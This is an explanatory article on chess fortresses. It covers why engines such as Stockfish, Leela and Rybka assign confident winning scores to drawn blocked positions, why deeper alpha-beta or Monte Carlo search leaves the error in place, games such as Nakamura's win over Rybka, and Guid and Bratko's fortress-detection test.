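# Chess fortresses and confidently wrong value estimates that deeper search does not correct

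## What a fortress is and how a chess engine values a position

In chess, a fortress is a drawn position in which the side behind in material has a defence that the opponent cannot break, even with the extra pieces. The defender can be down a bishop, a queen, or sometimes most of its pieces. Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and choose moves, have long scored such positions as wins for the side with more material, and searching further ahead has left the score almost unchanged. A large gap like this between the value a program assigns to a state and the result of correct play is called a misvaluation. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, has a similar weakness. The problem also matters to people who build AI agents on language models, because an agent's estimate of its own progress can be wrong and stay that way.

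### A king in the corner

A simple fortress needs only four pieces. Players label the columns of the board a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side, so a8 is White's far left corner. Black has only a king, on a8. White has a king on b6, a pawn on a6 and a bishop that moves on the dark squares. White wants the pawn to reach a8 and become a queen, but a8 is a light square and Black's king is on it.

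White cannot drive that king out of the corner, because nothing White has can attack a8. The bishop moves only on dark squares, and a8 is light. A pawn on the a-file attacks only squares on the b-file, and the White king may not move next to the Black king. If White takes away every square around the corner, Black has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. White therefore has to leave Black a free square, such as b8, and Black moves back and forth between that square and a8. White cannot stop the king from returning to a8, because the White king would have to guard a8 from a7 or b7, and both squares are next to b8. Pushing the pawn to a7 while the Black king is on b8 gives check, but the king returns to a8 and White is no closer to winning.

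With a light-squared bishop instead, White has the same material but can promote the pawn if it is White's move. The bishop checks the black king on a8 along the long diagonal, and the king goes to b8. The pawn then advances to a7 with another check. Because this bishop covers a8, the king must go to c8, and the pawn becomes a queen.

*The wrong pawn* (Müller, 2021) gives three conditions for the draw: the pawn stands on an edge file, the defending king reaches the corner, and the bishop does not control the promotion square. Chess players have known this since at least 1623, and the chess.com article *How To Build A Chess Fortress* lists it among the best-known fortresses. Club players learn it early, partly because it saves many lost games. The defender gives up their last piece for the pawn that would otherwise win, then moves the king to the corner.

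Bigger fortresses work on the same principle. The pawns are locked, the stronger side's king cannot get in, and the defender always has a harmless move. The harmless move matters because a chess player must move, and many defences collapse only when every available move damages them. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of creative play with the chess program AlphaZero, includes an extreme case among its variations on a puzzle known as the Penrose position. Black has an extra queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, but the queen and both rooks are stuck behind interlocked pawns and have no legal moves. The three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, so White's king can keep moving on light squares indefinitely and the position is a draw. Stockfish, the free engine that has dominated computer chess since 2020, rated it as bad for White, and worse than the original puzzle only because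 White's king stood in the centre. Stockfish did recognise some of the other variations as draws.

People misjudge fortresses too, in both directions. *How To Build A Chess Fortress* recounts that the American grandmaster Sam Shankland resigned a textbook drawn fortress at a top tournament in January 2019. In a 1959 game, Norman Whitaker announced that his rook would hold a draw against a queen, but modern databases of solved endgames show that his opponent had a forced win in 19 moves. Still, a person who knows the pattern can apply it without calculating. The argument above about the corner covers every possible continuation, however long, without listing any of them.

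### Static evaluation

A chess engine values a position using a static evaluation, which scores a position without looking ahead, and a search, which looks ahead and combines the scores of the positions it reaches.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a static evaluation that is close to the simplest an engine can use and still play recognisable chess. A pawn is worth 100 points, a knight 310, a bishop 320, a rook 500 and a queen 900. A small table adds or subtracts points for placement, so a knight on the central square e4 counts 330. The score is White's total minus Black's, measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Engines usually display it in pawns, with a plus sign when White is better.

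On this scale, the corner fortress scores 320 + 100 = 420 centipawns, or about +4.2 for White, before the adjustments for placement. The won position with the other bishop also scores about +4.2. In the Penrose variation, Black is 29.6 pawns ahead. The correct score for both fortresses is zero.

Programmers of serious engines added many more terms by hand, including king safety, the shape of the pawn chains, and files that might open later for a rook. A programmer can write a rule for the corner fortress because its conditions are short, but most chess knowledge does not come as a short list of conditions. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen once asked a strong player what exactly was wrong with one of its moves, hoping to turn the answer into code, and the player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

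Neural networks got around this by learning the evaluation from examples. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers announced that they had added an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", a small and fast network first used in programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network computes a score from basic inputs describing the board, rather than from concepts that experts had written down. Its developers trained it on the scores that searches of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) explains why the network is fast. A move changes only a little of the board, so the program updates only the part of the calculation that the move affects, which lets it evaluate millions of positions in one search. The network made Stockfish more than 80 Elo points stronger than it was with the hand-written evaluation. On the Elo scale of playing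 strength, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 percent. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written terms altogether. The current version, Stockfish 19 of September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, with scores supplied by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

So the teacher's scores in this kind of training are mostly other programs' estimates. If the teacher scores a fortress at +4, the network is trained to score fortresses at +4 too.

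AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on it, use larger and slower value networks, trained to predict the result of the game from the position. Many of these networks output three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss, where a traditional evaluation gives one number. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a fortress from a game in which Leela drew against Stockfish from a lost position. The paper's largest network gave a 2.2 percent chance of a win, 76.3 percent of a draw and 21.5 percent of a loss. It correctly gave the highest probability to a draw, but the remaining chance of a loss lowered its expected score to about 0.40, counting a draw as half a point.

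A Stockfish score of +1 once meant an advantage worth roughly one pawn. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the developers have since tied the scale to results, so +1.0 now means a 50 percent chance of winning and 0.0 means a nearly certain draw. A high score in a fortress therefore misstates the likely result, whereas one could still defend a high score from an older engine as a correct count of the pieces.

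### Looking ahead

No static evaluation is good enough alone. Klein's function gives White −0.55 in a position where White can deliver checkmate on the next move, because Black has more pieces near the centre. Search corrects this kind of mistake by playing out moves in memory, scoring the positions at the end of each line, and carrying those scores back to the position on the board. The result is called the backed-up value. Programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

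Stockfish and most traditional engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides. Here is a tree two plies deep, with scores in pawns from White's side:

| White's move | Static scores after Black's replies | Value carried back |
|---|---|---|
| First | +4.2, +1.5, +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Second | +0.3, remaining replies skipped | at most +0.3 |

After White's first move, Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the move is worth +1.5. After the second move, the first reply the program examines holds White to +0.3. The other replies could only lower that value, and White can already get +1.5 from the first move, so the program skips them. White plays the first move, and the backed-up value of the position is +1.5. This method, called alpha-beta search, gives the same value as a full search but examines far fewer positions. In a test by Klein at a depth of three plies,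 a full search visited 46,828 positions and alpha-beta search visited 9,050.

The +1.5 at the top of the tree is the static score of one position at the bottom, copied upwards. A true result replaces an estimate only where a line reaches the end of the game, by checkmate or a draw. Engines also avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange, usually by extending the line until no recaptures remain. Otherwise, if a line ended with White's queen capturing a defended knight, a piece count would show White a knight up, even though Black could take the queen on the next move.

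AlphaZero and Leela look ahead by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree one line at a time and averages the values it finds. In each extension, called a simulation, the program follows promising moves down the existing tree, adds a new position at the end, obtains a value for it, and updates every position it passed through. AlphaZero and Leela get this value from the value network, whereas the original form of MCTS got it by playing random moves until the game finished.

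The update is a running average. If a position has average value *M* after *V* visits, and a new simulation returns the value *E*, then

$$M' = \frac{M \cdot V + E}{V + 1}$$

In Klein's example, a position has an average value of 0.4 after five visits. A simulation then passes through it and ends in a new position worth 0.1, so the visit count rises to six and the average becomes (0.4 × 5 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.35.

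To decide which line to extend, the basic version of MCTS adds to each move's average a bonus that shrinks as the move collects visits:

$$M + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V_{\text{parent}}}{V}}$$

With *c* at about 1.41 and 16 visits to the parent, a move averaging 0.6 over 12 visits scores 1.28, while a move averaging 0.4 over 4 visits scores 1.58. The program simulates the move with the lower average next because it has examined that move less. AlphaZero and Leela also use their network's ranking of the moves to make this choice. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

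Because MCTS averages the results of its simulations, a single refutation shifts its value only a little until more simulations follow it, whereas the same refutation changes an alpha-beta value at once. Klein's basic MCTS program with random playouts missed a well-known five-ply combination after 2,000 simulations, while his equally basic alpha-beta program found it. A good value network narrows that gap considerably. Both methods, though, still get nearly all their values from the static evaluation.

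### The rules that end the game

In the corner fortress, White can keep trying to win by moving the bishop around while Black steps back and forth between a8 and b8, which players call shuffling. The game eventually ends under two rules in *Article 9*, the section on draws in the Laws of Chess published by FIDE, the international chess federation.

Under the repetition rule, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, with the same player to move and the same moves available. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw when each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims, FIDE rules make the game a draw automatically when a position occurs for the fifth time, or after 75 such moves in a row by each side, unless the last move gives checkmate.

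Engines track the fifty-move rule with a half-move clock, which counts the plies since the last capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw when the clock reaches 100. A side with a few spare pawn moves can therefore prolong a hopeless attempt to win for hundreds of moves by making one pawn move each time the limit approaches and varying the squares its pieces visit to avoid repetition.

### A strong program and a false win

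It is surprising that a program far stronger than any human can give a confident winning score to a position that a club player can see is drawn. *PAWN* (2026), a study of how neural networks value the pieces, puts the first Stockfish at 2747 Elo and Stockfish 18 at 3692, a gap so wide that the first version would be expected to win none of 100 games. Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, and it is stronger than any human even on an old computer. Its release notes, from January 2026, also list better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements, so its developers were still working on the problem decades after engines overtook the world champion.

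## Why searching deeper leaves the wrong value in place

An alpha-beta search returns the static score of a position at the end of some line, so searching deeper helps only when later positions are easier to score than the current one. They usually are, because pieces get traded and attacks succeed or fail. After 20 plies, a plain count of material predicts the result much better than it did at the start. But in a fortress, the position after 20 plies resembles the current one, and the static score is wrong in the same way for both.

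### A region that neither side gains by leaving

Call the side with more material the attacker, and give all scores from the attacker's side. Let R be a set of positions whose static evaluations all lie within a small margin ε of some number c. Two assumptions describe how the game can go:

- The attacker can stay. On the attacker's turn in R, at least one move leads to another position in R. If the defender leaves R instead, the attacker gets at least c − ε.
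- The defender can hold. On the defender's turn in R, at least one move leads to another position in R. If the attacker leaves R, the defender has an answer that holds the attacker to c + ε or less.

Write V_d(p) for the backed-up value of position p after a search of d plies. Then

$$c-\varepsilon \;\le\; V_d(p) \;\le\; c+\varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } p \text{ in } R \text{ and every depth } d.$$

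The proof goes one ply at a time. At depth zero the backed-up value is the static evaluation, which lies in the band by assumption. Now suppose the claim holds for every depth below d. If the attacker is to move, V_d is the highest value among the available moves. At least one of them stays in R and is worth c − ε or more. None is worth more than c + ε, because a move that stays in R leads to a value inside the band and a move that leaves R runs into the defender's answer. If the defender is to move, V_d is the lowest value among the moves, and the same reasoning works with the roles swapped. (The upper bound also relies on the engine not stopping a line in the middle of an exchange.)

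This argument does not depend on the true result. If the static evaluation gave +9 throughout R instead of +5, a search would return +9 just as steadily. The search can still change the value within the band, for instance by moving the attacker's king to a slightly better square, so the displayed score may even rise gradually.

The value can fall below the bound only through the rules of the game. Engines score a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule as zero, whatever the static evaluation, so a search deep enough to reach one can return a lower value.

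### A wall of sixteen pawns

In this invented example, White has pawns on a3, b4, c3, d4, e3, f4, g3 and h4, and Black has pawns on a4, b5, c4, d5, e4, f5, g4 and h5. Each pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn, and none can capture anything. White also has a king and a rook somewhere on the first two ranks, and Black has only a king, somewhere on the last three. White is a rook ahead, so a piece count gives +5.

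Neither king can cross, because the enemy pawns guard every gap in the wall. White can only try putting the rook on b3, d3, f3 or h3, where a Black pawn can take it. If Black takes, White has given up a rook for at most a pawn. Black can also ignore the rook, which attacks nothing from those squares. Since Black's king always has somewhere to go, the position is a draw.

R contains only 11,520 positions. White's king can stand on 16 squares, the rook on any of the other 15 of those, and Black's king on 24, which makes 5,760 arrangements, each with either side to move. There are far more lines of play through R, because White has on average 10.7 moves that stay in R and Black has 5.4, so each pair of moves multiplies the number of lines by about 58. Over the 50 pairs needed for a fifty-move draw, that makes roughly 10^88 lines. Alpha-beta search at best halves the exponent, and the remaining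 10^44 or so would still take about 10^28 years to search at 500 million positions a second.

White can avoid a draw by repetition until the fifty-move rule applies, because that takes only about 50 different arrangements of the king and rook, and 240 are available. So with the half-move clock at zero, a full search returns +5 at 99 plies and 0 at 100. Any spare pawn moves the attacker has delay the draw further.

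Those 10^88 lines keep passing through the same 11,520 positions. Engines save a great deal of work by keeping a table of positions they have already searched, but the value in the table is still a backed-up +5. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko used a table to search the endgame of king and rook against king, which has 28,056 positions after allowing for symmetry. They stored a value for every position at one depth and computed the next depth from those values. This let them search to 32 plies in time that grew in proportion to the depth instead of exponentially. The same method could sweep through the wall 100 times in a moment, but if it left out the fifty-move rule, it would return +5 however many sweeps it made.

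A different calculation on the same small table proves that White cannot win. It goes through the legal moves in all 11,520 positions, about 96,000 moves in total, and checks that Black can always stay in R and that White can leave it only by offering the rook. If White does so, Black can decline the rook and the wall stays shut. The proof needs no scores. Retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games, also gets its power from working through a table of positions. A forward search computes the best score at the end of a line and does not use the fact that the lines loop back to earlier positions.

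*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) found errors of this size in positions with known results. Gardner's minichess is played on a five-by-five board, where the pawns quickly block or capture each other. The study used a version of Stockfish adapted to the small board to prove that the game is a draw with best play. It also found completely equal positions that Stockfish scored as high as +6.

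### What averaging changes

MCTS has much the same problem as alpha-beta search, because its running average barely changes when every new evaluation is close to it. If a value network gives White an expected score of 0.95 throughout R, the average is 0.95 whether the search runs ten simulations or ten million.

Averaging is good at removing errors that differ from one position to the next. Suppose *n* evaluations have errors of typical size σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is then

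$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If σ is 0.4 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging a million evaluations reduces the error to 0.0004. If the correlation is 0.9, the error falls only to 0.38, and more evaluations would make no noticeable difference. Positions in a fortress have the same pawn structure and material, and usually most of the same piece placement, so a network that overrates one will probably overrate them all.

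Alpha-beta search discards a bad move by the attacker, while MCTS includes its result in the average. If the attacker gives the rook away in 5 percent of the simulations and those return 0.5, the average falls from 0.95 to about 0.93. Draws by rule also enter the average gradually, so a fortress score in Leela may fall slightly where an alpha-beta score would stay steady and then drop sharply.

MCTS doesn't reach the draws by rule much sooner either. In the wall position no move is better than another, so the simulations spread out. If they spread evenly, a million of them fill the tree to a depth of about seven plies. If the network strongly favoured certain moves, the search would go deeper along a few lines, but it would probably still fall well short of the 100 plies that the fifty-move rule requires.

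### Why training may not remove the error

If search cannot repair the static evaluation, the obvious remedy is a better static evaluation. A network learns by reducing its average error over the training positions, for example the mean squared difference between its value *v* and the target *z*:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(v(x_i)-z_i\bigr)^2$$

Suppose one training position in 10,000 is a fortress, and the network values each fortress at 0.95 when the correct value is 0.5. The squared error on each is about 0.2, but together they add only 0.00002 to the loss. If the total loss is 0.05, correcting every fortress in the data would reduce it by 0.04 percent. A tiny improvement on ordinary middlegames would reduce the loss by as much, and nothing in the training procedure favours the fortresses.

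Training can also produce a wrong value when the network cannot tell a fortress from positions that look like it. Suppose that for each fortress the data contain 20 similar positions in which the extra rook does win. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the single value with the lowest squared error over all 21 positions is their average, (20 × 1 + 0.5)/21, or about 0.98. Even perfect training would therefore give the fortress a value of 0.98. To do better, the network has to detect what distinguishes the fortress from the other 20 positions, which may be a single square through which a king can pass.

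All this assumes that the targets are right, but they often come from another engine. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (2026), a study of a rule change meant to reduce draws, trained its first network on about 362 million positions from the website Lichess that Stockfish had already scored. Its conversion treats a four-pawn advantage as a certain win, so a fortress that Stockfish scores at +5 is labelled a certain win in the data. Having the labelling engine search before scoring does not help much, since the backed-up value of a fortress is the same c.

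Training can sometimes overcome the error anyway. The largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gave 92.8 percent of its move probability to the only drawing move in the paper's fortress example. The frequency argument therefore gives a reason to expect the error to persist, but it does not show that a large enough network trained on good targets must keep making it.

### The horizon effect

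Fortress errors differ from the horizon effect, a better-known weakness of search that people often blame for them. Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). It arises because a program scores a line at the point where the search stops, so anything that would happen even one ply later doesn't affect the score.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes a three-ply search in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. If White retreats the bishop at once, Black's next pawn move closes the trap within the three plies, and the program finds that the bishop is lost. It then tries a pawn push that attacks a knight. Black's best reply is to capture the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. The search stops there, before Black can close the trap, so the program counts only the pawn as lost. A move later Black threatens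 to trap the bishop again, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Deeper search helps here because the bishop is lost within a few plies, and any search that reaches the loss gets the right answer. Berliner warned that moving the horizon is no general cure, since a longer threat can always lie beyond the new one, but each particular trap has a depth at which the score changes. In the wall, no such event occurs before the fifty-move draw, so a few more plies don't help. The fortress could also be called a horizon effect with the horizon 100 plies away, since an attacker who makes a pawn move to restart the count is delaying something unavoidable. A score that stays flat over many depths is a clue that the position is a fortress, and one test for fortresses,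 tried on the engine Rybka, relies on it.

Berliner's thesis also contains an early description of the fortress problem. In its example, White is a pawn ahead in a king and pawn endgame and wins by walking the king round the edge of the board through a3. The programs of the day searched five plies, moved the king to the centre because central squares scored well, and then found no better move than stepping back. Berliner points out that the position becomes a draw if White has an extra pawn on b4 and Black has one on b5. White is a pawn ahead in both versions, so counting pawns cannot distinguish the win from the draw.

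### Game-tree pathology

In some theoretical models, searching deeper also makes decisions worse, an effect known as game-tree pathology. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) traces this work to a simple model Beal built in 1980 to measure how much search improves an evaluation. Every position was a win or a loss, and the evaluation got each one wrong with a small fixed probability, independently of the others. To Beal's surprise, the values backed up by search were slightly less reliable than the static ones.

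Search makes the evaluation less reliable in lost positions, where every move loses. If there are 30 moves and the evaluation misjudges each resulting position with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one looks like a win is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 percent. The search then picks that move and scores the lost position as a win. Search helps in positions with several winning moves, because misjudging one of them doesn't change the result, but in Beal's model this gain was slightly smaller than the damage in lost positions.

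Chess programs were meanwhile getting stronger with every extra ply, so the model must have been incomplete. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) compared two artificial games that differ in one respect. In Pearl's game, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, two players take turns dividing a board of randomly marked squares and keeping one piece, until a single square remains and decides the result. Neighbouring positions in this game are unrelated in strength. In the second game, the board is set up so that neighbouring positions tend to have similar strength, as they do in chess. Only Pearl's game was pathological. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) tested versions of both games with five choices per move and seven moves left. Searching five plies instead of one lowered the rate of correct choices between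 a winning and a losing move from 59.4 to 53.8 percent in Pearl's game, but raised it from 96.9 to 99.8 percent in the other game.

A fortress is at the opposite end of this scale from Beal's model. The errors in R are nearly identical, so taking the highest or lowest of them neither increases nor reduces the error. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found pathology in two chess endgames. MCTS can also be pathological. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved that in a game where every inferior move loses, and with a large enough bonus for rarely visited moves, more simulations lead to worse decisions even if the evaluation is perfect. To compare their model with chess, they took the winner according to a 20-ply Stockfish search as the true result. They admit this is not ideal, and it would wrongly count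 a fortress as a win.

Pearl rejected the idea that search succeeds in chess because neighbouring positions are similar, since one bad move can ruin almost any position. He argued instead that real games are full of traps, lines that end early and whose result is therefore certain, and that deeper search finds more of them. By this explanation too, search works poorly in a fortress, because R contains no early ending for the attacker to find as long as the defender plays sensibly.

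Sadikov and colleagues took the exact number of moves to mate in every position with king and rook against king, added random noise, and searched. Deeper search did not make the values more accurate, but most of the remaining error was a shift in the same direction everywhere. Once they subtracted that shift, the values did become more accurate with depth. A shift that affects all moves equally does not change their ranking, and White played better with deeper search up to a point, as long as the initial noise was moderate.

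The error in a fortress is a shift of this kind, so it does little harm to the choice of moves inside R. It does more harm earlier, when the program can still choose whether to enter R. The program then compares a false +5 with a sound +2 elsewhere and heads for the fortress, while a program on the defending side avoids the one line that would save the game. In *Funny fortress position*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, zullil raised this problem with a modified Stockfish that could detect fortresses by searching. In a position with a queen against a rook and bishop, its output put White three to four pawns ahead at depths 1 to 9 and reached 0.00 at depth 15. But zullil objected that when such a position comes up at the very end of a line from the middlegame, there is no depth left to detect the fortress. The programmer replied that the engine extends the search at such points, though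 away from the main line it can do so only at shallow depths. Another participant suggested letting the engine finish the game against itself and moving the score towards zero if the result was a draw. That would take the value from a finished game, but a fourth participant pointed out that a quick game can miss the only move that breaks the fortress and end in a draw when the position is winning.

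## Rybka: a loss to Nakamura and a test based on flat evaluations

A wrong value does little harm while an engine shuffles its pieces inside a fortress, until its search reaches the fifty-move draw. A pawn move restarts the count, and the engine gives the resulting position the same false advantage. If that score is +3.7, the engine will give up as many as three pawns to avoid the draw. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top chess engine of the time, by waiting for this mistake.

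Nakamura and Rybka played on the Internet Chess Club with three minutes each and no time added for moves. As Copeland recounts in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns until the two sides' pawns locked together across the board. He then twice gave up a rook for a bishop or knight, which is called an exchange sacrifice. On the simple piece values given earlier, two such trades are worth between 3.6 and 3.8 pawns, but rooks need open lines, and there were none. Rybka found no way through and, as the fifty-move limit approached, opened the position with a pawn move that Copeland calls a serious error. It then missed a fortress that apparently would have saved it, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

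The clock also affected the result. At three minutes a side, a 271-move game allows about two thirds of a second per move, and Copeland writes that Rybka was in massive time trouble when it missed the fortress. The false value explains why Rybka opened the position, but with more time it might still have drawn.

Rybka had made the same kind of mistake in a slower game a year earlier. In September 2007 it played a match in Mexico City against the engine Zappa, with an hour per side and 20 seconds added for each move. Doggers watched the fourth game from beside the board and describes it in *What a way to win*. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa had a reliable fortress and no winning chances, but its operator declined because he knew that Rybka was ahead in material and would give up a pawn to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. Zappa won the game, and the match by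 5.5 to 4.5.

Such a pawn move doesn't always backfire. In a game from the same week, included in the comments under *GM Fontaine vs Rybka* (Polgar, 2007), Rybka and grandmaster Fontaine had equal material behind locked pawns. Fontaine moved his king back and forth between d1 and e1 for almost 50 moves. With the half-move clock at 99, Rybka pushed a pawn. Fontaine captured it, which the annotator marks as a mistake, and one of Rybka's rooks got into White's position and decided the game.

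*More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) describes a draw between Mackenzie and an older engine, Fritz 7, playing at reduced strength. Mackenzie had blundered away two exchanges, but by move 45 the position was completely blocked. Fritz made pawn moves on moves 94 and 142, each time shortly before the fifty-move limit, and conceded the draw on move 192. Mackenzie later gave a position from the game to Fritz 9 at full strength, which scored it +2.6 for White and still gave +2.6 after fifteen minutes of analysis. Mackenzie wrote that any human could see in fifteen seconds that White's rooks had no way in. The postscript, however, works through several ways for White to open the position and does not settle whether the game is a draw or a win.

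Nakamura had practised this way of playing. One of Mackenzie's readers had watched him give up material for blockades in very fast games against a computer, then draw under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. But the method requires patience, and Mike Klein's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* describes a game from a 2014 match in which Nakamura closed the position against Stockfish, opened it himself on move 115, and lost. The rules let him consult an old copy of Rybka in that game. He said afterwards that Rybka had found a plan for White that gave an advantage of nearly a pawn, so he had decided not to wait.

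### Values that stop rising

Mackenzie thought a programmer should be able to build a detector for blocked positions, but expected trouble with positions that are almost blocked. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) proposed a test that uses only the engine's scores, not the pawn structure.

Guid and Bratko reason that an evaluation has to guide the engine towards checkmate as well as indicate that it is winning, so the value should rise as the win gets closer. A deeper search reaches positions closer to the win, so the backed-up value of a won position should rise with depth. In a fortress the attacker makes no progress, so the value levels off. They also expected several moves in a fortress to have nearly the same value, because they all lead to the same aimless play.

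Let V_d(p) again be the backed-up value of position p at depth d, and suppose the engine searches to every depth from m to D. The first part of the test then asks whether

$$\max_{m\le d\le D}V_d(p)\;-\;\min_{m\le d\le D}V_d(p)\;\le\;\tau$$

for some small threshold τ. This formula makes the idea more exact than Guid and Bratko did. They wrote that the values stay "practically the same" from a certain depth on, without giving a number for τ or a rule for choosing m.

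Guid and Bratko took 12 positions that the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses in *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual*. Two of the best engines of the day, Rybka and Houdini 1.5a, searched each position to depths from 2 to 20 plies. Both engines' values levelled off in all 12 positions. Houdini's oscillated slightly, but Guid and Bratko considered this negligible compared with the changes expected in a won or lost position. In an elementary fortress from the manual, Rybka's top five moves had practically the same value from 9 plies on, and identical values at 20 plies.

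The paper's main example shows how a false value can lead an engine to miss a win. White can capture Black's queen with a knight, and every leading engine did so. Black recaptures with a pawn, leaving White with a queen against a bishop, then closes the last way in with the pawns on the other side of the board. Rybka's score for the resulting fortress stayed between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20. The scores are apparently from Black's side, since White has the queen. White wins by leaving Black's queen alone. Dvoretsky's plan is to bring the white king to a4 and the knight to b3, where they can win the pawn on a5.

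Running the test on the final position would be too late, because White has already taken the queen. The engine would have to test positions at the end of its lines before choosing a move, and little search depth may be left there, as zullil objected about the modified Stockfish. Guid and Bratko left open whether an engine would have time for the test during a game. They suggested it for composing chess problems and for correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and, in this period, used engines. A correspondence player who sees a high score stop rising can look for another plan.

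### A breakthrough that costs two pawns

Some positions look like fortresses but have one way through. In another position from Dvoretsky's manual, White has three pawns left, on f4, g3 and h4, and wins by pushing the g-pawn to g4. If Black takes it with the f-pawn, White pushes the f-pawn to f5, and if Black takes it with the h-pawn, White pushes the h-pawn to h5. White gives up two of the three pawns to break the barrier.

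With its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the push at any depth up to 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko set it to return an exact value for every legal move, the push became its first choice at 17 plies.

The push probably stayed hidden beyond 17 plies because strong engines save time by searching unpromising moves less deeply, and a move that gives up a pawn looks unpromising. Alpha-beta search also normally gives rejected moves only an upper bound, so an engine can report the same bound at every depth while a move's real value rises. These bounds never hide the best move, however, so they alone would not have hidden the push.

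Guid and Bratko's procedure has four steps:

1. Search the position to successive depths and check whether the best value has stopped rising.
2. If it has, compute exact values for all legal moves, to whatever depth is affordable.
3. Look for a move whose value rises with depth, even if it is still well below the best move.
4. Search the opponent's replies to that move and check that the value keeps rising.

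In the example, the value of the push rose between 2 and 10 plies, long before it became the first choice. The values after Black's two best replies, the two captures, also kept rising and eventually passed those of the moves Rybka had preferred. On an ordinary computer of the time, with a 1.83 GHz processor, Rybka took less than ten seconds to compute exact values for all moves to 12 plies.

Guid and Bratko already knew the solution to this example, though. A position may have 20 or 30 legal moves, and the values of some bad moves might also rise for a few plies. One example can't show how often that happens, but if it is common, step 3 gives a long list of candidates and the engine has to spend most of its time on step 4.

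### Won positions with flat values

The test caught all twelve fortresses, but it could still miss many others. A test that misses 22 percent of all fortresses would catch every one in a random sample of 12 about 5 percent of the time. Dvoretsky's examples are also not a random sample, since an author picks clear cases for a textbook. Guid and Bratko called for a larger trial on a statistically significant set of positions.

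The more serious gap is that all 12 positions were fortresses. Guid and Bratko did not run the test on a matching set of won positions, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate, the share of won positions the test would wrongly flag. That rate matters because fortresses are uncommon. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 positions with a large advantage are fortresses, and the test catches them all. If it also flags 5 percent of the other 990, it produces about 50 false alarms, and about one in six flagged positions is a fortress. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, about two in three flagged positions would be fortresses.

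Guid and Bratko's own paper contains a clear false alarm in the endgame of king and rook against king, one of the most elementary wins in chess. When Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated engine of 2006, searched 4 plies or more, it gave every winning position in this endgame the same value, 4.92, unless it found a checkmate. It correctly scored the positions as won, but its scores did not show which were closer to mate.

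Guid and Bratko had Rybka play 100 games from positions where White can force mate in 16 moves. The defender used a tablebase, a database with the exact result of every position with few pieces, so it always held out as long as possible. Searching 10 plies, Rybka failed to win 19 of the games within the fifty-move limit, and its wins took 32 moves on average. Even at 12 plies it failed to win several games. At 2 plies, where the values still differed from one position to the next, it won every game and needed considerably fewer moves. The 2-ply games started from randomly chosen positions, many of which must have been easier than a mate in 16, so the comparison of move counts is not exact. Even so, a 10-ply search should have no trouble winning this endgame.

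No threshold τ can flag the queen-and-bishop fortress without also flagging the rook ending. Rybka's value varied by 0.06 in the fortress, but in the rook ending it did not vary at all until the search reached a checkmate. The second sign also fails, because every move that keeps the win in the rook ending has the same value.

The breakthrough position is a second false alarm. With normal settings, the values of the top-ranked moves stayed practically the same up to 20 plies, although White was winning. Guid and Bratko treated this flat profile as a reason to look harder, which is sounder than treating it as proof of a draw. A flat profile shows that the engine has found no way to make progress, either because none exists, as in a fortress, or because its evaluation gives no credit for the steps towards one, as happened with Rybka in the rook ending.

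Later versions of Rybka no longer had the problem in the rook ending, so the result of the test depends on the engine's evaluation as well as the position. An evaluation that rewards driving the lone king towards the edge will rise as the win approaches, while one that only counts the rook will stay flat. The test can also miss a fortress, because the value may rise slowly if the evaluation rewards small improvements that the attacker can make without breaking through.

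### Tests on later engines

Five years later, Guid and Bratko's *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017) tested the assumption behind the method on a large set of positions from real games. As assumed, the values of won positions tended to rise with search depth, and those of lost positions tended to fall. Guid and Bratko also repeated the fortress test with Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation, and described the 12 positions in the original experiment as a subset. They still called fortress detection an unsolved task.

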